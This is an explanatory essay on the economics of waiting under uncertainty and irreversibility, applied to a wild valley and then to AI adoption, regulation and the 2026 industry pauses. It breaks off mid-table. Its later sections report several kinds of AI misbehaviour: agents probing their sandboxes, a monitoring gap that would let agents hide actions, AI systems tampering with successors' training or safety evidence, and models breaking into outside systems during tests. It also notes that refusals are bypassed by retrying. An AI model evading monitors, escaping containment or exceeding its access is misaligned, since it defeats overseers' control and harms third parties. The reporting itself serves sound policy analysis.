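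*Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* concludes that uncertainty about how well other goods could replace nature's services raises the economic value of natural capital, even though it also raises the discount rate for those services.

### Is a change of preference a discovery?

Beltratti and colleagues interpret the change in tastes in their model in two ways. A new generation may like different things, or people may discover that some part of the environment has a medical use. The mathematics is the same for both. Mäler and Fisher (2006) likewise describe decisions with uncertain costs and benefits as decisions made "when future preferences are uncertain".

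The two interpretations can lead a planner to different conclusions about whether to leave the choice open. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that later people will value the wild valley at 100 and keep it, and a 0.6 chance that they will value it at 10 and develop it.

If later people will have discovered what the valley was worth all along, their judgement is evidence about something today's planner also cares about. Waiting is then worth 70, as in the original example, and the planner should let later people decide even if they are likely to disagree with today's opinion.

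If later people will merely want something different, nobody has learned that today's view was wrong, so the planner has to choose whose preferences to judge the outcome by. Waiting is still worth 70 by later people's preferences, because they will get what they want, but it may be worth much less by today's preferences.

| How the planner values the wild valley | Develop now | Leave the choice open | Preserve for good |
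|---|---|---|---|
| As later people will | 60 | 70 | 46 |
| At 10, whatever they come to think | 60 | 34 | 10 |
| At 100, whatever they come to think | 60 | 70 | 100 |

A planner who is sure the valley is worth only 10 should develop it now, before later people can protect it, and one who is sure it is worth 100 should make it a permanent reserve. A planner should leave the decision to later people only if she accepts their valuation, either because they will know more or because the valuation is theirs to make.

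One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether today's people would change their minds if they knew what later people will know. They probably would if a plant in the valley turned out to cure a disease, but they might not if later people had simply grown used to artificial landscapes. Many changes involve both new knowledge and new tastes. Beltratti and colleagues observe that people in industrial countries have come to value clean air and biodiversity more over recent decades, which could reflect better knowledge of pollution as well as different tastes.

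Development may itself change what people want. People who grow up beside a reservoir may never miss the valley beneath it, so if the planner judged the loss by their preferences, destroying the valley would make the loss look smaller. Beltratti and colleagues rule out this effect by assuming that development does not influence how tastes change. *Preservation and exogenous uncertain future preferences* (Le Kama, 2001) makes the same assumption and solves special cases of their model.

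### Who pays for the wait?

In the valley, waiting is worth 10 more than developing now, after subtracting the 10 in first-period benefits that the planner gives up. An uncounted harm of more than 10 during the wait would make developing now the better choice. Suppose the development would also have protected a village from floods in the first period, and the analyst left out flood damage worth 12. Waiting is then worth only 58, compared with 60 for developing now, so the planner should develop now.

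Even if the analyst counts every cost, the people who bear the costs of waiting may not be the ones who benefit. People in the first period lose 10 for certain. With probability 0.6, the planner then develops the valley anyway, and nobody has gained from the delay. With probability 0.4, the valley proves to be worth 100, 40 more than developing at once would have brought. The expected gain from waiting is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10, but all of the benefit goes to people in the second period.

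If people lose income while the planner waits for a survey, the government could borrow to compensate them and let later taxpayers repay the debt, but it cannot compensate someone who drowns in a flood during that wait.

Without compensation, whether to wait may depend on how rich each group is. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. If people in the first period have half the income of those in the second, their loss of 10 counts as 20. That equals the value of the news, so waiting is no better than developing now. If they are poorer still, the planner should develop now.

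Preservation can also harm animals. Project Isabela, which began in the Galápagos Islands in 1997, restored ecosystems for giant tortoises by killing at least 140,000 goats, 18,000 pigs and 1,000 donkeys. The project cost $10.5 million, but Treich estimates the loss of animal welfare at more than €2.7 billion. The estimate combines an animal welfare score, a measure of each species' capacity for welfare and a conversion into money. Treich's *Valuing Animal Welfare* (2025) also describes this method. Treich assumes that each goat loses six years of life, each worth 2 per cent of a healthy human year. This values the loss at €17,520 per goat, which implies about €146,000 for a healthy human year.

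The calculation bases capacity for welfare on the number of neurons in the forebrain, which is a debatable measure. It also gives every animal the highest possible welfare score and counts only the animals killed, not those that benefited. Treich raises the possibility that some wild animals suffer so much that their lives are not worth living. If that were true of the goats, the killing might have spared them suffering overall, though this would matter only to a planner who gives animals some weight.

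### Protecting those who are absent

Leaving a choice open protects an absent party only if whoever decides later knows about its interests and gives them weight. In the valley with animals, a permanent reserve was worth 126. If the planner instead leaves the choice to someone who counts only people, that person will develop the valley whenever people value it at 10. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 50, or 102. This is much more than the 60 from developing now, but the animals are safe only if people value the valley enough to keep it.

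The valley is safe in both cases only if the later decider gives the animals' welfare more than half its full weight. At exactly half, the wild valley in the bad case is worth 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50, the same as development. The decider also needs an accurate estimate of the animals' welfare. A decider who gave the animals full weight but believed their welfare was worth only 20 would value the wild valley at 30 in the bad case, and would still develop it. Research that corrected this belief would be worth 24. The same research would be worth nothing if the decider counted only people, because it would not change the decision.

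Future people are better placed than animals to benefit from keeping a choice open, because some of them will make the choice and will know what they want. Animals will depend on people to represent their interests in either period, and anyone who dies during the wait won't benefit from keeping the choice open.

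## What do economic models of AI adoption say about waiting?

Economic models of AI adoption lead to different conclusions about waiting, mainly because they make different assumptions about information and reversibility. In some, people learn about the harms of AI as time passes, while in others they learn only by using it. Some models assume that people can stop using AI once they know it is harmful, and others assume that they can't. The models also differ in whose gains and losses they count.

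### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, such as education and social media. Each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, but each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. If a disaster does strike, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and they suffer damage forever.

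In the simplest case, a planner should let a sector switch only if

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is its yearly rate of arrival if one is coming. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and D is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output.

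The left side is the current gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. Dasgupta's condition for developing the forest had the same form. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

In this model, the reason not to switch today is the chance of bad news, as in Bernanke's rule. The prospect of growing more confident is not a reason to wait, because a sector can reverse its choice freely until a disaster strikes. Adoption increases over time because the chance of bad news falls while the gain in productivity rises.

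In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. They set the initial chance of a disaster at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes twenty years to arrive on average. When it arrives, each sector using the new technology has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to stop using it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have adopted the new technology.

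| Years from the start | New technology grows at 2.6% a year | New technology grows at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| Time to full adoption | 43 years | 59 years |

The faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier but takes longer to reach every sector. In year 30, for a sector where a disaster would do yearly damage worth twice the sector's output, the current gain from switching is 16 per cent of the new technology's output with slower growth and 42 per cent with faster growth. But the damage grows with the technology too. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a net loss that starts at $1 a year is worth about $71 today if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The expected loss on the right side of the condition therefore rises from 15 to 70 per cent of output. The gain exceeds the expected loss only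 for the slower-growing technology, so this sector should adopt that one and hold back from the faster-growing one.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, after some date, faster growth of the new technology never increases adoption and can reduce it, but that date can come too late to matter. If the discount rate in their example were 6 per cent and nothing else changed, full adoption would take about 31 years at the slower growth rate and 24 at the faster one. Their example's result that faster growth delays adoption therefore depends on a discount rate barely above the technology's growth rate.

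Firms adopt too fast because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In another of the paper's examples, a disaster that costs society four times a sector's output costs the firm only twice its output. At the slower growth rate, firms adopt the technology in about 92 per cent of sectors by year 30, while the best share for society is 29 per cent.

A government could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected damage its firms ignore, but it would need to know a great deal about every sector. A single tax rate cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that harms everyone else, and so be among the first to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest banning the technology in the most harmful sectors until a set date. They prove that some such ban is better than no regulation when sectors differ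 only in the damage they would do and suffer, but the proof does not establish how long the ban should last.

The model's main limitation is its assumption that people learn equally fast whether every sector uses AI or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may in practice speed up learning or increase the risk.

### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harms by using AI. This applies the earlier argument about learning by doing to a new technology. A planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding this out in the first period equals the share that has adopted it. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers may detect the harm without anyone adopting AI.

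This example is invented, because Gans gives no numerical case. In each period, full adoption brings $10 billion of benefits and, if AI is harmful, $30 billion of damage. There is no discounting. A laboratory has a one-half chance of detecting the harm, if there is any. The table shows the planner's best first-period choice and its expected value over both periods, in billions of dollars.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Source of information | If adoption can be undone | If adoption cannot be undone |
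|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Adopt fully: 2 | Adopt fully: 2 |
| 30% | Laboratory | Adopt fully: 5 | Wait: 4 |
| 30% | Use | Adopt fully: 8 | Adopt 58%: 3 |
| 35% | None | Never adopt: 0 | Never adopt: 0 |
| 35% | Laboratory | Wait: 3 | Wait: 3 |
| 35% | Use | Adopt fully: 6 | Adopt 46%: 1 |

When the planner can undo adoption and learns from use, full adoption is best even at a 35 per cent chance of harm, although AI then loses money on average. The planner accepts an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period to find out whether to continue. In this example, this is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 50 per cent.

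When adoption is permanent, the planner faces the same trade-off as with a trial on part of the valley. If the planner adopts a share x now and everything later unless harm appears, the expected value is

(1 + x)(b − μd) + μ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

Here b is the benefit of full adoption, d is the damage and μ is the chance of harm. The first term is what the plan would be worth without any news, and the second is the value of the news.

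Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours earlier adoption. This holds when people can undo adoption, but when they cannot, it holds only for a planner who would otherwise reject AI. If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, a planner who expects no news would adopt AI everywhere, while one who can learn from use would start with only 58 per cent adoption. A planner who would otherwise reject AI should try it only if the chance of harm is below about 38 per cent. A formula in Gans's January 2024 draft gives this limit as 43 per cent, but at that probability never adopting AI is better.

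The argument for early adoption, like the case for a trial in the valley, depends on harms appearing in time. In the model, full adoption reveals any harm within one period. On the other hand, laboratories can miss effects that depend on how people respond. Gans's example is a new social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes behaviour more broadly once many people use it.

Preparing for harm reduces the value of learning about it. In the reversible case with a 30 per cent chance of harm, learning from use raises the expected value from 2 to 8, a gain of 6. If better cybersecurity or retraining for displaced workers cut the possible damage from 30 to 20, the gain from learning would fall to 3. Adopting AI would be more worthwhile, but the government would have less reason to adopt it early as a test.

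*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) considers two competing designs for a technology, either of which may prove harmful. One way to prepare is to fund research on both designs, so that people can switch if the leading one turns out to be harmful. Another is to improve the leading design until it is worth using despite the harm. Suppose each research success adds 10 to a design's value and the possible harm is 15. After one success, a harmful design is worth −5 and people should abandon it, but after two it is worth 5 and they should keep using it. Gans therefore finds that governments sometimes have reason to concentrate research on one design. He also finds that making firms liable for harm often works better than banning a design in advance, because liability makes firms consider the harm while still letting them respond to news.

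### A speed limit that follows the news

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning, from larger deployments and from the passage of time. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it weighs gains more heavily relative to losses than society does.

The regulator first works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. Suppose again that the technology has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, and that full deployment is worth 10 per period if it is safe and −20 if it is harmful. This time the firm can also deploy at a tenth of full scale. That would reveal by the second period whether the technology is harmful, whereas waiting without deploying has only a one-half chance of revealing a harm.

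The regulator finds the best plan by working backwards from the second period. After a small deployment, it would move to full scale if the technology proved safe, for a gain of 10, and otherwise stay at a tenth of full scale and lose 2. The second period is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2, or 6.4, on average. The small deployment earns an average of 0.1 in the first period, so the whole plan is worth 6.5. Deploying fully at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4, so the regulator would start small.

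It then turns this plan into a cap on the firm, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit. The firm may deploy up to a tenth in the first period, and fully in the second if no harm has appeared. Without the cap, a firm that counted only half of society's losses would deploy fully at once, because it would value that at 8 and starting small at 7.1. In this example, the cap raises society's expected gain from 2 to 6.5.

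The firm may still go more slowly than the cap allows, but this does society no harm. The firm cares less about losses than society does, so if its private information is bad enough to make it hold back, society would want it to hold back too. Using this reasoning, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in a broad class, which includes taxes, gives society a better result in the worst case. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) illustrates the weakness of a constant tax on research with a worst case in which a firm learns nothing at first, and later the risk of bad news leaves it barely willing to continue.

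They also prove that, when the technology has only a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This removes one of the difficulties with later decision-makers, but a new regulator with different aims could still change the rule.

The theorems do not determine how low the cap should be. To set it, a regulator needs to know how much harm is possible and how quickly evidence would arrive. The theorems also do not cover a firm that is more cautious than society. A company that feared lawsuits but earned little of the public benefit might deploy too slowly, and a cap cannot make it go faster.

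### A firm's own reasons to wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), by Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, examines when a single company should install AI. A company can deploy AI now, wait for better models, or pay for a pilot that teaches its staff how to use AI. Tewari proves that greater uncertainty about future models can make waiting and pilots more valuable but does not affect the value of deploying now. A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs.

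Faster progress can also give a company reason to wait. Suppose deployment is 80 per cent likely to be profitable next year, and the company would learn nothing extra by deploying now. Then an improvement in next year's models favours waiting if a system installed today could gain less than 80 per cent of that improvement.

The company's best choice may not be the best one for society, because the payoff function includes only the company's own profits. If an AI system made money by harming other people, the deployment would count as a success in Tewari's model. The model also leaves out what other firms and regulators could learn from the company's pilots, so the company might run too few of them.

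### Waiting for safer AI

In other recent models, a delay is valuable mainly because researchers use it to make AI safer. This differs from quasi-option value because safety research can reduce a risk even if nobody learns how large the risk was.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would give them about 1,400, because the AI would develop medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A failed launch would kill everyone. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if the chance of failure, x, satisfies

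(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This allows a risk of up to 97 per cent, but the limit depends heavily on the assumed medical benefit. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent.

If safety research reduces the risk, the choice is when to launch. Under Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, about 2.5 per cent of people alive today die each year, so a year's delay reduces their chance of benefiting by the same proportion. With a 20 per cent risk, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 percentage points. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and about four years when it halves the risk each year. If research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, launching at once is best.

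Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it.

One version of his model also includes learning. The planner does not know the initial risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent with equal probability. The planner tests the system as safety work proceeds, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. A single pass before any safety work would lower the planner's average estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 per cent. Under the best policy, the planner launches sooner after passes and later after failures. Bostrom finds that testing raises the expected value only slightly, because the model's tests are infrequent and unreliable.

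The case for an early launch depends on whose lives count. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, not future generations or digital minds. Among those people, the old and sick gain most from an early launch because they might not survive a delay, while the young and healthy can wait for a safer system. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore generally favours launching sooner.

Counting future generations could reverse the answer. If the risk is 10 per cent and another year of research would reduce it to 9, people alive today should launch now, because the delay would harm them about as much as 2 percentage points of added risk. People who might live centuries from now would lose little from a year's delay and would have a better chance of existing. Bostrom does not claim to have settled what policy should be, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, including secret development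 and stronger competition between countries.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. The regulator has to set the rule before finding out how productive safety research is. Gan proves that a developer needs at least

T = ln(h / c) / s

months to keep the first promise. Here h is the monthly risk rate of the final system without any safety research, c is the ceiling, and s is the fastest rate at which research can reduce the risk.

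In Gan's scenario, h is 57 times c and s is 0.236 a month, so T is about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay gives the developer 30 months. That leaves room for research to be slower than expected, but if it were less than 57 per cent as productive as expected, no rule could satisfy both promises.

Gan's proposed plan devotes the first year entirely to safety research. Development can then follow its original schedule, one year late. It needs a much smaller share of the developer's computing power because the total has quadrupled by then, and the rest goes to more safety research. The plan fulfils both promises if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as expected. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

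A year is also roughly the longest that a leading developer can pause alone in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) before a rival overtakes it. This result follows largely from the model's assumption that the rival needs 12 months to catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which waiting makes AI safer but a rival may launch first. The paper compares the payoffs of leading and following, but leaves it to future research to value the option to wait.

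### Theorems and chosen numbers

Several of these results are theorems, so they hold for any numbers that satisfy the model's assumptions. But the answers a government would most want, such as how long to wait, all depend on numbers that the authors chose or that a user would have to supply.

| Model | Proved from the assumptions | Depends on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | After some date, faster growth never increases adoption | Whether that date comes before full adoption |
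| Gans | Learning from use favours early adoption if people can undo it | How much to adopt when they cannot |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | An adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result | How low the limit should be |
| Tewari | Uncertainty never makes waiting less valuable | Whether a company should wait |
| Bostrom | The highest acceptable risk, for given lifespans | How long to pause |
| Gan | The least time needed to meet a risk ceiling | Whether a year's delay is enough |

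None of these papers measures what a delay in deploying AI would be worth. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled a survey answer to get their 20 per cent chance of disaster. With the survey's 10 per cent, full adoption at the slower growth rate would take about 32 years instead of 43. The 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed in Gan's scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover this century at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

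## Do the assumptions hold for AI deployment decisions?

The assumptions behind quasi-option value (QOV) hold for some decisions to deploy AI and not for others. For example, publishing a model so that anyone can copy it is irreversible, but a company that only sells access to a model can withdraw it. AI companies learned something from the pauses of 2026, mostly by running tests rather than by waiting. If a company waits, a competitor may also release something similar, which leaves the company with little to decide.

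### Which releases can a developer take back?

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. The developer can publish the weights, or keep them on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that keeps the weights can monitor users, ban some of them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers permanently, because people can run copies on their own computers.

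A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing its weights, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. When one published model refused some of AISI's test tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

The same permanence makes published weights useful. A hospital can build on a published model knowing that no supplier can change it or take it away, a benefit the developer could not offer if it kept the power to recall the model.

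Withdrawing a hosted model stops further harm but does not undo harm already done, and the developer can fully recall the model only if nobody has stolen its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model, partly to protect its weights better. Training a dangerous model therefore creates some risk of an irreversible release, even if the developer never intends to publish it.

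Irreversible harm could also begin inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI systems that a company relies on for its own research, and that could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe. If nobody noticed, the tampering could permanently raise the chance of a later catastrophe, and keeping the system from the public would not prevent the tampering.

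Dependence on AI builds up more gradually. Tewari treats a company's decision to install AI as irreversible because the company cannot recover the installation cost. The company can still switch the system off, but this becomes harder as it rewrites its procedures and loses the staff who used to do the work. In the two-period valley, developing at once was better if restoring the land would cost less than 25. Suppose giving up an AI system costs nothing at first, but 5 more for each year people rely on it. If the other numbers are the same as the valley's, adopting the system now is better than waiting only if people will discover any harm within five years. A government could slow the rise in this cost by requiring hospitals and banks to keep a working alternative.

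### What did the pauses of 2026 teach?

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, and OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

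Time alone would not have revealed those flaws, so the pause resembled research that leaves the valley intact. Part of its value was QOV, since OpenAI could not have fixed flaws it had not found. But OpenAI also barred its models from the internet, which would have reduced the risk even if the tests had found nothing.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much safer the result was. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

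A withheld release is clearer evidence that information can change a decision. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns early enough for the company to keep the model from the public. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

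Anthropic's delay had less to do with learning. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the start of training for the next one from November to January. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve security and to move more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Such work mainly makes the model safer, and that benefit is separate from QOV.

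Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to add this second benefit of waiting to their model of speed limits. They assume that a harmful technology can become safe over time, and that large-scale use doesn't speed this up and may slow it down. A cautious start then gives society more time to learn about the technology and a better chance of repairing it.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The wait has QOV only if something the company finds in those two weeks could lead it to restrict the model.

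Companies learned some things only by running their models. In 2026, several disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Unlike a biologist's study of plants in an intact forest, these tests did harm. The information also didn't arrive automatically. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and after a newspaper made inquiries, Google disclosed in September what had happened in May.

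Other facts emerge only when many people use a system. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises Gans's argument, gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. None of the 2026 pauses could have settled these matters. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that some side effects may appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough, so a quick trial might not reveal them either.

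People can also learn about a risk too late to act on it. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that a model whose weights were already public could turn newly published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, a finding listed in its *Open-weight models*. If the model had been hosted, its developer could have responded by restricting access.

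### Does one developer's patience keep the choice open?

The standard model assumes that the valley stays unchanged while the planner waits. A developer that holds back an AI system cannot assume the same about its own situation, because others may release a similar system.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better on an index that combines many tests. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

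The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models. For cybersecurity skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, and Epoch AI measured six to seven months in October.

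The lag also gives people time to prepare. If a developer gives security teams early access to a powerful hosted model, those teams have a few months to fix weaknesses before everyone can use an equally capable model without the same safeguards. But the developer cannot extend that period indefinitely by holding back its own model.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its safety policy in February 2026. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep its models' risks acceptably low. Anthropic now argues that if one company pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors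 are blazing ahead".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay highly capable models in two situations:

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

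Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and the delay announced in November shows that it may sometimes do so.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change was smaller than it looked. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they feared that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own policies.

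A simple calculation shows how much depends on rivals. Suppose waiting is worth 70 if no rival moves and 40 if one does, while acting now is worth 60. If p is the chance that a rival moves, waiting is worth

70(1 − p) + 40p = 70 − 30p

This exceeds 60 only if p is below one third. Several rivals can together push p above that limit even if each is unlikely to move. If four companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of moving, the chance that at least one does is about 34 per cent.

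How long a developer can safely wait depends on how predictable a rival's timing is, as well as on the rival's average delay. If the rival will certainly take four months, the developer can safely wait almost that long. If the rival takes four months on average but is equally likely to move at any moment until it does, the chance that it has moved reaches one third after about seven weeks.

But the calculation assumes that acting first prevents the loss a rival would cause. If a rival's move would also reduce the value of acting now to 40, acting now would be worth 60 − 20p. Waiting, worth 70 − 30p, would be at least as good however likely the rival was to move. A developer that cites competition as a reason to hurry therefore has to explain how its own release would make society safer. Anthropic says that a leading company can do better safety research and has more influence. That may be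 true, but any company in a race has an interest in believing it.

An agreement between developers could change the answer. If it reduced p from 50 to 20 per cent, the value of waiting would rise from 55 to 64. The developers would then wait, because waiting would be worth 4 more than acting now.

### Who would use the information?

Even without rivals, the planner in the valley had to be more than 50 per cent confident that the later decider would use the information well. With the payoffs above, a 20 per cent chance that a rival will move raises the required confidence to 75 per cent.

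Developers usually get the information first and can act on it within days, but they lose money by acting on bad news. According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's own reasons for changing its policy was that reaching a new level of capability would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must submit a report to outside review only in narrow circumstances. Its chief executive and board can also change the policy.

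Anthropic has had public shareholders to consider since November 2026, but they do not always object to delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. However, one rise in a share price is weak evidence, and Amodei called the delays "costly".

A regulator can restrain all the companies in its country and can count harms to people who are not their customers, but it depends on those companies for much of its information. Its reviews also need to cover releases that can't be reversed. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of certain closed models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, the framework covers models that a developer could still withdraw but not those that nobody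 can. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, and for risk assessments that include models used only inside AI companies. Such rules would let a regulator act before a release.

An international body could restrain rivals in several countries at once, which no national regulator can do. It would need member countries to agree on what counts as dangerous, let inspectors in and enforce the rules within the few months before open models catch up. No international body can currently stop a developer from publishing weights. So for now, a company usually makes the later decision, sometimes supervised by one government.

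### What does waiting cost?

Amodei supports a slower pace but calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposes a halt because he thinks that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that companies can build it safely. Gans points out that people who adopt AI earlier also become more productive earlier.

Some of these losses would be permanent. Suppose AI will lead to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. A six-week delay would then result in about 1,150 more deaths. Bostrom's argument for an early launch rests on losses of this kind. They belong in the same calculation as the irreversible harms of releasing AI too soon, as with the two irreversible losses in climate policy.

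The size of the loss depends on what people have to do without. When Anthropic postponed its next model, its existing models stayed available. A medical researcher lost the next model's improvement over the current one for at least six weeks, and a drug would still have to go through trials. A ban on all use of AI would cause a far larger loss. Bostrom's figures, which assume a far larger medical benefit, are little help in estimating the loss from a delay as short as Anthropic's.

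Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, one published model cost $0.28 per task and a comparable closed model cost $12.50. Published models can also help with defence, as when the AI company Hugging Face used one to help protect itself during an attack in 2026.

The case for delay is strongest when a short wait could prevent a large and permanent harm. Restricting access for a few months gives security teams time to repair systems that millions of people use. If they don't make the repairs, the delay only postpones the harm.

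### Arrow and Fisher applied directly to AI

Researchers have begun to cite Arrow and Fisher in work on AI, though about different kinds of decisions. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) examines tasks that people do entirely on computers but AI cannot yet do reliably, such as planning a patient's cancer treatment. Li lists irreversible consequences as one of five characteristics of these tasks, and argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value will undervalue keeping options open and commit too early.

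The warning is useful but too broad. As in the valley, maximising expected value leads to a mistake only if the calculation leaves out the later choice. An AI agent that planned several steps ahead could count the benefit of asking a person before deleting a file or sending a payment.

Li also thinks the main difficulty in these tasks is that people interpret the same information differently, and that more data will not settle the disagreement. This weakens the connection to QOV, because a delay has no QOV if no data could change the choice. A family might still reach agreement by talking, and an analyst could count what the family learns about the patient's wishes as information, but Li does not make that argument.

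In Li's examples, waiting can also be irreversible. In one, a social media post that may incite violence has reached two million shares in four hours. The platform may silence a legitimate protest if it removes the post, but it may let violence begin if it waits for more information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is closer to the original theory, because in it, limiting the deployment of a technology today keeps open the option of stopping tomorrow. Tewari repeats a warning by Adner and Levinthal that not every series of decisions creates an option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose and a meaningful decision still to make. A developer that pauses while its rivals advance may have only the credible right to act later.

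### Different answers for different decisions

The case for waiting has to be made separately for each kind of decision.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | What can they learn first? | What the theory supports |
|---|---|---|---|
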